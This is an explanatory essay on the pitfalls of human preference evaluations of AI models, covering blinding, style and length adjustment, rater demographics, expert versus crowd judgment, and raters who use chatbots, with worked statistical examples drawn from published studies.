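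People who could tell the answers apart did not rate them significantly differently. Their odds of giving the AI answer a more favorable rating, relative to the therapist's, were about 20% lower, with a 95% range from 46% lower to 19% higher. That range rules out a very large effect of recognition but not a moderate one.

### What recognition could have done to GDPval

In GDPval, each model attempted 220 professional tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a human professional's file, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours of expert work.

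Patwardhan and colleagues kept the comparisons "as blind as possible" but concede that style may have revealed which model wrote a file. They mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok used its own name. They did not edit style or content because they wanted to preserve what each model had produced. They had also told all participants the purpose of the project, so the experts had a reason to wonder which file came from the AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, makes a stronger claim about the blinding, describing the experts as ranking the unlabeled files "without knowing which is which".

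Some of the clues were also faults in the work. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. An expert who marked such a file down may have objected to the squares themselves or to the use of AI they revealed, and a study can't hide this clue without repairing the work. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for such problems, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better formatting could explain the whole increase, but part of it could also have come from experts recognizing the AI less easily.

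Experts who recognized Claude Opus 4.1's files could have pushed its win-or-tie rate of 47.6% in either direction. They may have marked the files down because an AI made them, perhaps one that might take over part of their own job. That would make the figure too low, but it would be too high if they expected AI work to be better and graded it generously. OpenAI did not tie pay to the results, and none of the paper's authors graded the files, which removes two reasons to favor the models.

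Multiplying the share of experts who recognized the AI by the effect of a visible label gives a rough estimate of how much recognition changed the result. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points. If 40% of the experts recognized Claude's files as AI and reacted like those readers, recognition lowered Claude's result by 3 points, and it would have been about 51% without recognition. If all the experts did, it would have been about 55%. If those who recognized the AI favored it equally strongly instead, the corrected figures would be about 45% and 40%.

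The label experiments make it more likely that 47.6% is too low than too high, but they tested ordinary readers on literary passages and everyday questions. Accountants who check a spreadsheet for an hour can base their judgment on much more than a label. Even a score of 55% would not establish that Claude had reached parity, because equal systems score 60% on this measure if a fifth of their comparisons are ties.

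Chance could have moved the result by a similar amount. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points either way. But each task was used in nine comparisons, so in the worst case the data would be equivalent to only 220 independent comparisons, with a margin of nearly 7 points.

Recognition could also have affected the models' ranking, even though each model's work was compared only with human work. If experts disliked AI work, the model whose files looked most AI-generated would have lost the most votes.

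Outsiders can't answer these questions from the published data, which don't include which experts recognized the AI or how those experts voted. The public release contains the prompts and reference files, and a sample record in EvalScope's documentation also includes a scoring rubric. Outsiders can use these to grade new outputs, but not to recheck the original votes.

OpenAI's experts wrote a justification for every choice, and its researchers have already used a model to sort these by the reasons for each loss. The researchers could also search the justifications for remarks about AI authorship and see whether the experts who made them voted differently. An expert might recognize a file without mentioning it, so a better test would show a sample of the pairs to new experts from the same occupations and ask only which file came from the AI. That should take far less than an hour per pair.

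A later version of the paper, for a 2026 conference, keeps the 47.6% figure but corrects the claim that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half" of tasks to "just under half". It also mentions that "items were not randomized", which seems to refer to the order of the tasks, not to which file an expert saw first.

The results have changed more than the method. In an update for the same conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report that several models exceeded 50% and that the best reached roughly 74%. A shift of 7.5 points would put that model between about 66% and 82%, still above the 60% mark for equal systems. Recognition could have determined whether Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to match the professionals, but a 7.5-point effect could not explain the newer model's lead.

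Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is a separate ranking that uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with one another. A "judge panel" makes these blind comparisons, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If the judges are language models, hiding the models' names may do little to blind them, since Fable 5.2 could name the company behind nearly every text from the three largest labs.

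## Separating style from quality

A rater who likes bullet points and has never heard of either model is fully blind, but still casts some votes based on style. Suppose model X uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and model Y in 30%, independently of each other. If all the answers are equally good and such raters pick the bulleted one 60% of the time when only one has bullets, X wins 55% of comparisons. Random placement doesn't change that figure, and a blinding check wouldn't detect the problem.

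Whether the extra five points are an error depends on whether the bullet points made X's answers more useful. To remove style from a comparison, researchers can either rewrite all the outputs in one style before anyone reads them or correct the votes for style afterwards.

### Rewriting the outputs

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research ideas with those of experts. Forty-nine paid researchers each wrote one project proposal, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The researchers and the agent followed the same template, with sections for the problem, the method, the experiments and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, because people might write in a livelier or less formal tone than the agent.

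Next, 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews, about two per idea. They judged 49 ideas in each of three groups: human ideas, AI ideas that the agent had ranked highest, and AI ideas that the study's first author had picked from the agent's output. The reviewers scored the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility.

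The rewriting seems to have hidden the source of the ideas. In a small check, expert judges who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many guesses they made. With only 20 guesses, for example, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Rewriting can also damage the content, so the first author checked every human proposal by hand to make sure its ideas had survived. This check would catch a missing experiment, but it is less likely to catch a lost emphasis or a clever point that now reads as routine. A checker from outside the team would have been more convincing.

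A language model rewrote all three groups of ideas, so the study has no reviews of the original texts. The novelty result holds for the ideas as the reviewers read them, but it doesn't show whether the rewriting widened the AI's lead, narrowed it or had no effect. The model probably changed the experts' prose more than the AI's. This would have lowered the experts' scores if their own wording had helped to convey what was new in their ideas, or raised them if their wording was clumsy.

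If reviewers had also scored the original proposals, subtracting the AI's lead among the rewritten versions from its lead among the originals would show how much style had contributed. At the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid, about two extra reviews for each of the 49 human and 49 AI ideas would have cost roughly $5,000.

Rewriting outputs in a common style suits comparisons of research ideas because a reader can separate an idea from its wording. It is less suitable for chatbot responses, whose wording is part of what the user receives.

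### From proposal to finished project

A proposal can also look better than it is, even when raters don't know its source. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how ideas worked in practice by recruiting 43 experts to carry them out. Each expert chose a topic and received a randomly assigned human or AI idea on it, without being told the idea's source. The experts spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

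The table gives the average scores, out of 10, for the same 19 human and 24 AI ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

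The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals and lower on all four as finished projects. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human lead among finished projects is much less certain. When each idea's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the four differences is statistically significant. Four of the second study's five main measures do significantly favor the human ideas if every review is treated as independent, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent.

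The experts also spent about 20% longer on the human ideas (113 hours against 94), which might have produced slightly better projects. But reviewers rated the two groups equal in code quality and in how closely the experts followed the original ideas.

Style is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. The people who carried out the projects wrote the papers, and they were randomly assigned ideas, so good and bad writers should have been spread across both groups even without rewriting. The evidence available to reviewers did change. Blinding stops reviewers from favoring a source, but reviewers of a proposal still have to predict whether a method will work, while reviewers of a completed project can look at the results.

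### Adjusting the votes

Statistical adjustment leaves the outputs as they are and adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and is positive when A has more of it. Each γ (gamma) is that feature's influence on the votes, and analysts estimate it together with the models' scores. If every γ is zero, style made no difference and the formula is the ordinary one without style terms. Otherwise, the scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched in length and layout.

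Analysts can estimate γ because a model's answers vary in style from prompt to prompt. Suppose model X usually, but not always, writes longer answers than model Y. If X wins more often on the prompts where its answer is unusually long, the estimated γ for length is positive, and the formula treats part of X's success as an effect of length.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, on Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS had started. It covers length and three kinds of formatting: headings, bold text and lists. For length, z starts from a relative difference:

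(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which are nearly the same length. It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because one is twice as long as the other, even though the gap is still 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales these values so that the γs for different features are comparable.

Length had the largest γ, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, the usual choice, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, γ for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, γ for lists included some of the effect of length.

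Now suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0.405. Suppose also that X's answers are always longer than Y's by 1.14 units. With γ at about 0.25, length accounts for 0.285 of the 0.405:

0.405 − 0.285 = 0.120

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.120) = 53%

Adjusting for length gives X a win rate of 53% and cuts its lead on the chess-style scale from 70 points to 21. If X's answers had been longer by 1.7 units, length would have accounted for more than the whole lead, and the adjustment would have put Y ahead.

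### How far the rankings moved

Style control changed Chatbot Arena's ranking considerably in August 2024. The table gives some of the changes for all prompts and for the harder ones. Models whose scores were too close to separate could share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
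| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Adjusting for length and layout left the top model in first place, but two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell well below the much larger models with which they had shared sixth place. Claude 3 Opus rose, mainly because it used little formatting. Adjusting for layout alone moved it from 16th to 8th, and adjusting for length alone only to 14th.

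A year later, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reported similar results from a leaderboard built into the company's own chat application. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, ranked first in the unadjusted votes and fourth after adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, while GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its API, and adjusting for formatting alone lifted it from ninth to fifth. A developer could probably have fixed the missing formatting with an instruction to the model.

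Chi and colleagues applied the same method to Copilot Arena, with very different results. Longer code suggestions won more often (γ = 0.21, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), but the adjustment changed no model's score by more than 0.01. The three tiers of the ranking stayed the same, and only adjacent models in the middle tier swapped places.

Correcting for a clear preference for length may not change the ranking, because the correction to a model's score depends on both γ and how much its outputs differ in length from its rivals'. If all the models write suggestions of the same average length, length can decide many individual votes without helping any model overall. Code suggestions also differ less from one another than chat answers do, and the programmers' preference for the suggestion shown on top had already narrowed the gaps between the models' scores.

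Arena still lists style control as a use of its Bradley–Terry ratings in its 2026 FAQ. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients (γ) had stayed fairly stable over time, but they don't carry over to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently.

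The same formula can correct for influences other than style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the list of style features to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

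### What the coefficients can't separate

A feature's γ measures its association with winning, but the feature need not be why those answers won. Copilot Arena showed both suggestions at the same time, so programmers couldn't know which model had caused the wait. Its γ for a model's delay was still −0.17, meaning that slower models tended to lose, although the interval just reached zero. Either the result is chance or the slower suggestions were worse for some other reason.

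On Scale AI's platform, where users could watch both answers load, the slower answer won more often. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. They may sometimes be right, because some of the slow models were working through the problem before they answered. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh when the company adjusted for loading time alone. If the extra time made its answers better, the adjustment penalized the model for that improvement. The company found that thinking helped on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the overall results much.

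Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality. A model may write more because it knows more about the subject, or because it shows the steps of a calculation that a careful reader would want to check. LMSYS gives worked reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better, and describes its analysis as observational for that reason. Similarly, Arena concedes that a positive tone may go together with better answers. An adjustment removes more of the difference in quality when the feature it controls for is more strongly correlated with quality.

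### Reversing the lengths

An experiment can separate length from a model's other qualities more directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one with practicing lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level described how deep, precise, complete and clear the work should be. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

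But the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons. No adjustment formula could have separated quality from length in these votes, because there were almost no pairs in which the weaker output was longer. Yang and colleagues therefore created such pairs by keeping each excellent output and generating a new version of the weaker one, long enough to reverse the gap in length. If the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000.

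Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments of pairs that they had seen before, now with the lengths reversed. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To work out how much of the original lead came from length, the researchers split it into a length part, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length was therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point lead over an even split. If the two outputs had been equally long, the excellent one would have won an estimated 57% of the time.

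The 66% figure is correct only if being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. The experiment measured only the sum of the two effects, 26.7 points. If being longer helped by 5 points and being shorter hurt by 21.7, length would explain only a quarter of the original lead. Lawyers might well react this way if they tolerate a long memo but distrust a short one shown next to a fuller version.

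The calculation also assumes that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length. If the extra words contained useful analysis, the weaker output also improved in quality, and the 66% overstates the effect of length. The figure understates that effect if the extra words were padding that annoyed the lawyers. A third group of pairs, with the weaker output regenerated at its original length, would have shown how much regeneration alone changed the votes, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

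With only twelve lawyers, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the share associated with length runs from about 44% to 94%. Even the lower end is large, and the result is harder to dismiss than a correlation in leaderboard votes because the researchers changed the lengths themselves.

In the original votes, the lawyers' preference for the better output hardly depended on how much longer it was. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in words and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much. Arena's formula, the usual one for style control, assumes that the advantage keeps growing with the relative difference in length, so for raters like these it would correct too little when the gap was small and too much when it was large.

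### Should researchers remove style?

The argument for removing style from a ranking is that people consult the ranking to learn which model does the work better, but raters' votes depend partly on length and layout. According to this argument, length and layout don't make the work better, and researchers can remove their influence without removing much else, so the adjusted ranking is a better guide than the unadjusted one.

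The evidence that votes depend on length is strong and comes from two chat platforms, a code editor and an experiment with lawyers. But people want different things from a ranking. A company that feeds a model's answers into a database has no use for headings or a friendly tone, while someone choosing a chatbot has to read its answers, so style may matter to them.

The claim that length and layout don't make an answer better is open to doubt, though it is sometimes clearly true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Companies can also exploit such preferences. In April 2025, Arena stated that Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "customized" for human preference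 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Clarity and layout are often part of quality. Instructions for replacing a tap are easier to follow as numbered steps than as one long paragraph, so a reader has good reason to prefer the numbered version. A legal memo may need more pages because it covers more of the ways a deal could go wrong. An adjustment that treats every such advantage as bias will underrate the model that communicates better, because the formula only counts lists and headings and doesn't measure whether they helped.

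It is best to publish both figures. In the worked example, "60% as written, 53% after adjusting for length" is more informative than either number alone. Someone using the models as they come should look mainly at the 60%, if their tastes resemble the raters'. A developer who plans to specify the length and format of every answer should care more about the 53%, because a short instruction can change a model's layout much more easily than its knowledge. A large drop, like Grok-2 mini's from 6th to 18th, is itself informative.

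Reporting both a plain and an adjusted figure has drawbacks. A company can advertise whichever makes its model look better, so researchers should choose the headline figure before collecting votes. The true difference in quality also doesn't have to lie between the two figures, though readers may assume it does. If the longer answers won because they contained more correct information, the adjusted figure is too low and the plain one may be about right. If raters also liked a chatty tone that the formula left out, both figures could be too high.

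When the two figures indicate different winners, researchers can shorten a sample of the longer model's answers, check that no facts were lost, and have new raters compare each version with the same rival's answers. If the model wins just as often with its short answers, length didn't cause its lead. If it loses with them, the researchers still have to find out whether the cut text was useful to raters, for instance by asking them to complete a task with each version.

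## Which people are asked to judge

A study's raters rarely match its target population, the group whose preferences the researchers want to know, such as all adults in Britain or everyone who pays for a chatbot. One reason is self-selection, since people who choose to join a paid panel or vote on a website may be younger, more patient or fonder of AI than those who don't.

When two pools of raters disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. Suppose someone asks how to move photos to a new phone. Model X gives a two-line answer that doesn't explain how to find the settings menu, while model Y explains every tap. Young raters prefer X 65% of the time, and old raters prefer Y 65% of the time. Each group prefers the answer that would save it the most trouble, so each ranking is right for the group that gave it. Averaging the two results would show the models as tied, which isn't true for either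 group.

Position effects are different because raters wouldn't defend them. A rater who learned that she had picked an answer because it was on the left would want to change her vote, but one who had picked the short answer because she knew where the menu was would not. Group differences that are errors can be identified in the same way. If the old raters had missed that one of Y's steps deletes the photos, they would change their votes on finding out.

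### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to measure such differences. They paid 23,404 participants £9 an hour to compare 28 models, and sorted the participants into 22 overlapping groups: six by age and country, eight by ethnicity and eight by politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. The median conversation was six turns, twice the required minimum, and the task took about 15 minutes.

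Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best of the 28 models. The researchers measured how far the groups disagreed by comparing each model's rank within a group to its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

The most striking case is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, which ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 10th among Britons aged 55 and over. That comparison mixes age with country, but the model also ranked lower among older raters within each country, falling from 1st to 5th in the United States and from 2nd to 10th in Britain. Older raters also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of comparisons against 9.7% for the youngest.

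All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies raters to researchers, so the company benefits if readers conclude that it matters who votes. Prolific has no obvious stake in which model wins and has published the data for others to check.

### How much of the shift could be chance

Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are close together. Each HUMAINE group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in roughly 160, and its win rate in that group had a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, they would be about 1.1 points apart. Chance alone would then move the average model by two to three places in a ranking by raw win rates, about as much as the whole age effect.

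Petrova and colleagues used their own version of the Bradley–Terry model rather than raw win rates. It moves each group's results towards the overall result, and moves them further when the group's own votes are weak evidence. This technique, called partial pooling, removes much of the noise but not all of it.

The ethnic groups offer a rough check on what remained. All 22 groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved ranks by similar amounts in each. Across ethnic groups the total shift, including chance, was only 1.3 places. Independent shifts add up as squares, so if chance contributed 1.3 places to the age shift as well, the real part is

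√(2.8² − 1.3²) ≈ 2.5 places

Most of the age effect therefore looks real. The check isn't conclusive, because the model sets the strength of the pull separately for age, ethnicity and politics, and may have left more noise in the age estimates. A better test would be to shuffle the age labels among participants at random and see how large a shift the same analysis produces.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, reanalyzed votes from HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena. They grouped HUMAINE's raters by ethnicity and politics but not by age, so they didn't test the largest shift. Their results do show how easily small groups can mislead. Arena visitors who wrote in English preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Flash. The Chinese result comes from five votes. If Chinese-speaking visitors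 really preferred Opus 4 by 55% to 45%, five votes would still give Flash a majority 41% of the time. This pair also had the most disagreement of 253 pairs of models, and the most extreme result out of many is more likely to be a fluke.

A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with the chances set so that the pick doesn't lose on average to any single rival. Khalaf and colleagues had more than 37,000 Arena votes on 23 models. They calculated a maximal lottery from 80% of the votes and tested it on the rest. Its win rate was about 6 points lower on the new votes, so part of its apparent strength had been luck. Splitting such data by age or language leaves much less for each group.

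### Reweighting the pool

If researchers know how their pool differs from the target population, they can correct for it with post-stratification. They calculate the win rate in each group and then average the groups by their shares of the population instead of their shares of the pool:

adjusted win rate = sum of (population share × win rate in the group)

Suppose 60% of a study's raters are young and only 10% are old:

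| Age group | Prefer model X | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 65% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Old | 35% | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |

X's plain win rate is 0.60 × 65% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.10 × 35% = 57.5%. Weighted by the population's shares, it is 0.30 × 65% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.37 × 35% ≈ 49%. X had a comfortable lead in the pool, but the population would slightly prefer Y.

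The correction reduces precision because much of the result now depends on a few old raters. With 1,000 raters and one vote each, the unadjusted figure has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points and the adjusted one about 4. The study has shown that X's lead came from the age of its raters, but 49% is too close to 50% to declare Y the winner. Reducing the adjusted margin to one point would take about 17,000 raters from the same pool. Recruiting more old people in the first place would be much cheaper. Petrova and colleagues did this by giving each of their groups a similar number of comparisons.

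Reweighting can't represent people who are missing from the pool. If the pool contains no one over 75, giving extra weight to raters of 60 means assuming that the two groups agree. Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a group. People over 55 who do online tasks for money are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. If they prefer X 35% of the time but people over 55 in general do so only 25% of the time, the correct figure in the example is 45%, which weighting by age can't recover.

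Weighting by several characteristics is also difficult because age, ethnicity and politics can combine in unexpected ways. HUMAINE's model adjusts for each characteristic separately and leaves out the combinations, since many of the combined groups are tiny. For example, there were only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

Researchers also have to choose the right population. Census weights like HUMAINE's suit a question about the public. A company whose customers are mostly under 35 would get a more useful answer by weighting the ratings to match its customers' ages, and in the example that could put X ahead again.

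A correctly weighted average still hides the disagreement. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose publishing a mix of models chosen to do as well as possible in the group where it does worst. In the example, always offering Y gives young people an answer they prefer to X's only 35% of the time. Choosing between X and Y by coin toss raises the lower of the two age groups' results to 42.5%. Applied to Arena's votes, the usual maximal lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version that protects each language group included four models. A lottery is of little use to a person choosing one chatbot, but the four models make a helpful shortlist.

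### Professional translators and crowd workers

Experts and amateurs can disagree because experts notice mistakes that amateurs miss, and because the two groups may like different things. Machine translation is a good place to study the first reason, since a mistranslated word is wrong whether or not the reader notices.

In the classic study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators both scored translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people.

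| | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the human translations, Chinese–English | 2 and 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Ranks of the human translations, English–German | 1, 2 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Gap between best and worst score, Chinese–English | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gap between best and worst score, English–German | 0.46 | 1.84 |

The crowd ranked a machine first for Chinese–English, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. The crowd's average scores were also closer together, which looks like attenuation from raters overlooking errors. Bias probably played a part too. The crowd placed one human translation fifth, and it was a deliberately free paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favor literal translations because they are easier to check. Some of the differences in rank may be chance, since the crowd gave each passage one rating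 and the professionals gave it three. But having fewer ratings would tend to widen the gaps between average scores, so it can't explain why the crowd's gaps were smaller.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a similar earlier result. In a comparison across 11 languages, crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

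These results no longer reflect how well machines translate. In the 2026 English–Japanese test described earlier, professional annotators who saw one translation at a time ranked four machine systems above a human translator. The earlier findings about raters have held up longer. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), WMT's two standard methods both require annotators to mark each error in the text. MQM also records each error's type and severity and calculates a score from them. ESA leaves out the types and asks for an overall score from 0 to 100.

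The choice of annotators still matters when they are asked to mark errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators using a new method called RATE marked 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had found, while the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. The method explains some of this difference, but much of it seems to come from the people, because another set of annotations made with the assessors' own method, ESA, covered 52% of the RATE errors. Some of the extra marks may reflect personal taste, and a longer list of errors doesn't necessarily change which system wins.

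Expert pools are small. For the 2022 contest, seven professionals marked errors in the English–German translations and four in the Chinese–English ones, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). With only four people, one unusually strict translator or one strong dislike can affect the whole ranking, especially if the work is badly divided among them.

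Some researchers now save experts' time by giving them text in which software has already marked errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that revising such marks revealed missed errors and cut annotation time by up to 12%. However, tired annotators may accept the software's marks without much thought, in which case the result is no longer an independent human judgment.

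### Trained writers and general readers

Disagreement between experts and amateurs is harder to settle in fiction, which has no equivalent of a mistranslated word. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs imitate 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared the human and AI passages blind, in random order and with random placement. The writers never judged their own work.

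| Share of votes for the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than these percentages do. For the writers' verdict on style in the last row, its odds ratio of 8.16 is the AI's odds of winning (about 2.9 to 1) divided by the human's (about 0.35 to 1), equivalent to an AI win rate of 74%. The percentages for prompted AI come from the same conversion.

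The general readers must have had a different preference from the writers, because careless voting can't explain why the two groups chose different winners in the first row. If general readers had shared the writers' taste but half of them had voted at random, the AI would have won about 38% of their votes and still lost. The general readers agreed very little with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.41 for the writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because tastes in fiction vary. But with 19 general readers for each pair, even a weak shared preference shows up in the total.

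The writers' verdict is less certain than it looks because it rests on 28 people, who made about 51 judgments each. The 95% range for their 27% runs from about 20% to 35%. They were also comparing colleagues' work with that of a machine that might compete with them, and they may have recognized the machine's writing. The more confidently a commercial detector identified a prompted passage as AI-written, the less the writers liked it, while general readers showed no such aversion. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the writers preferred to human work. Fine-tuning may have improved the writing or only made it harder to recognize as AI-written, and the votes are consistent with both explanations.

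A publisher who wants to know what will sell should give more weight to the general readers. An editor at a literary magazine has reason to trust the writers. The case for experts is stronger for professional work, because a client can't easily tell whether a contract leaves out a clause. GDPval used graders from each occupation it covered. The models in this fiction study are now old, and general readers and writers may disagree differently about current ones.

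### Screening, pay and repeat raters

Researchers screen raters to remove people who don't do the task properly. Fewer than half of the roughly 488,000 crowd judgments in WMT 2019 came from workers who had passed quality control, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

Chakrabarty and colleagues accepted only Prolific members whose previous clients had approved all of their work. They asked raters to explain each choice in two or three sentences and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That limit catches only the worst cases, because most people take three or four minutes to read two 450-word passages. For HUMAINE, a language model monitored the conversations for one-word messages and pasted text, and Petrova and colleagues removed participants after three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the total.

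Screening raters can also change whose preferences a study measures. For example, people who write short messages may prefer short answers, and excluding them would then lower the score of a model that gives short answers. Researchers can show whether screening changed the result by publishing it with and without the excluded raters.

Payment can raise or lower the quality of judgments. Better pay attracts skilled people and gives them a reason to take care, but a fixed fee for each task also rewards those who finish quickly. In the fiction study, the trained writers received $75 for ten judgments of quality and the general readers about $15 an hour. The study can't show what difference pay made, because the two groups also differed in training.

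Repeat raters make a study look larger than it is. HUMAINE's participants could take part once for each group they belonged to, and again in later rounds with new pairs of models. If every rater casts three votes, and votes from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 3,000 votes carry about as much information as 2,140 votes from separate people. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error from the number of readers as well as the number of votes. Limiting votes per person would also keep a few enthusiasts from dominating the results.

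### Raters who ask a chatbot

If a rater pastes both outputs into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the study records the chatbot's judgment instead of a human's. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, in which Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 tasks they submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of the submissions, and this rate did not rise over time.

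The average does not show that 5% of the workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A few such heavy users would have little effect on a study with thousands of raters, but in a study with 20 raters who cast 50 votes each, a single one could supply 5% of the data.

The true rate may be higher than 1% because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It may be lower because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker. The figure also covers every kind of study, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. The rate may therefore be higher for careful comparisons of two long documents, which take longer and pay better.

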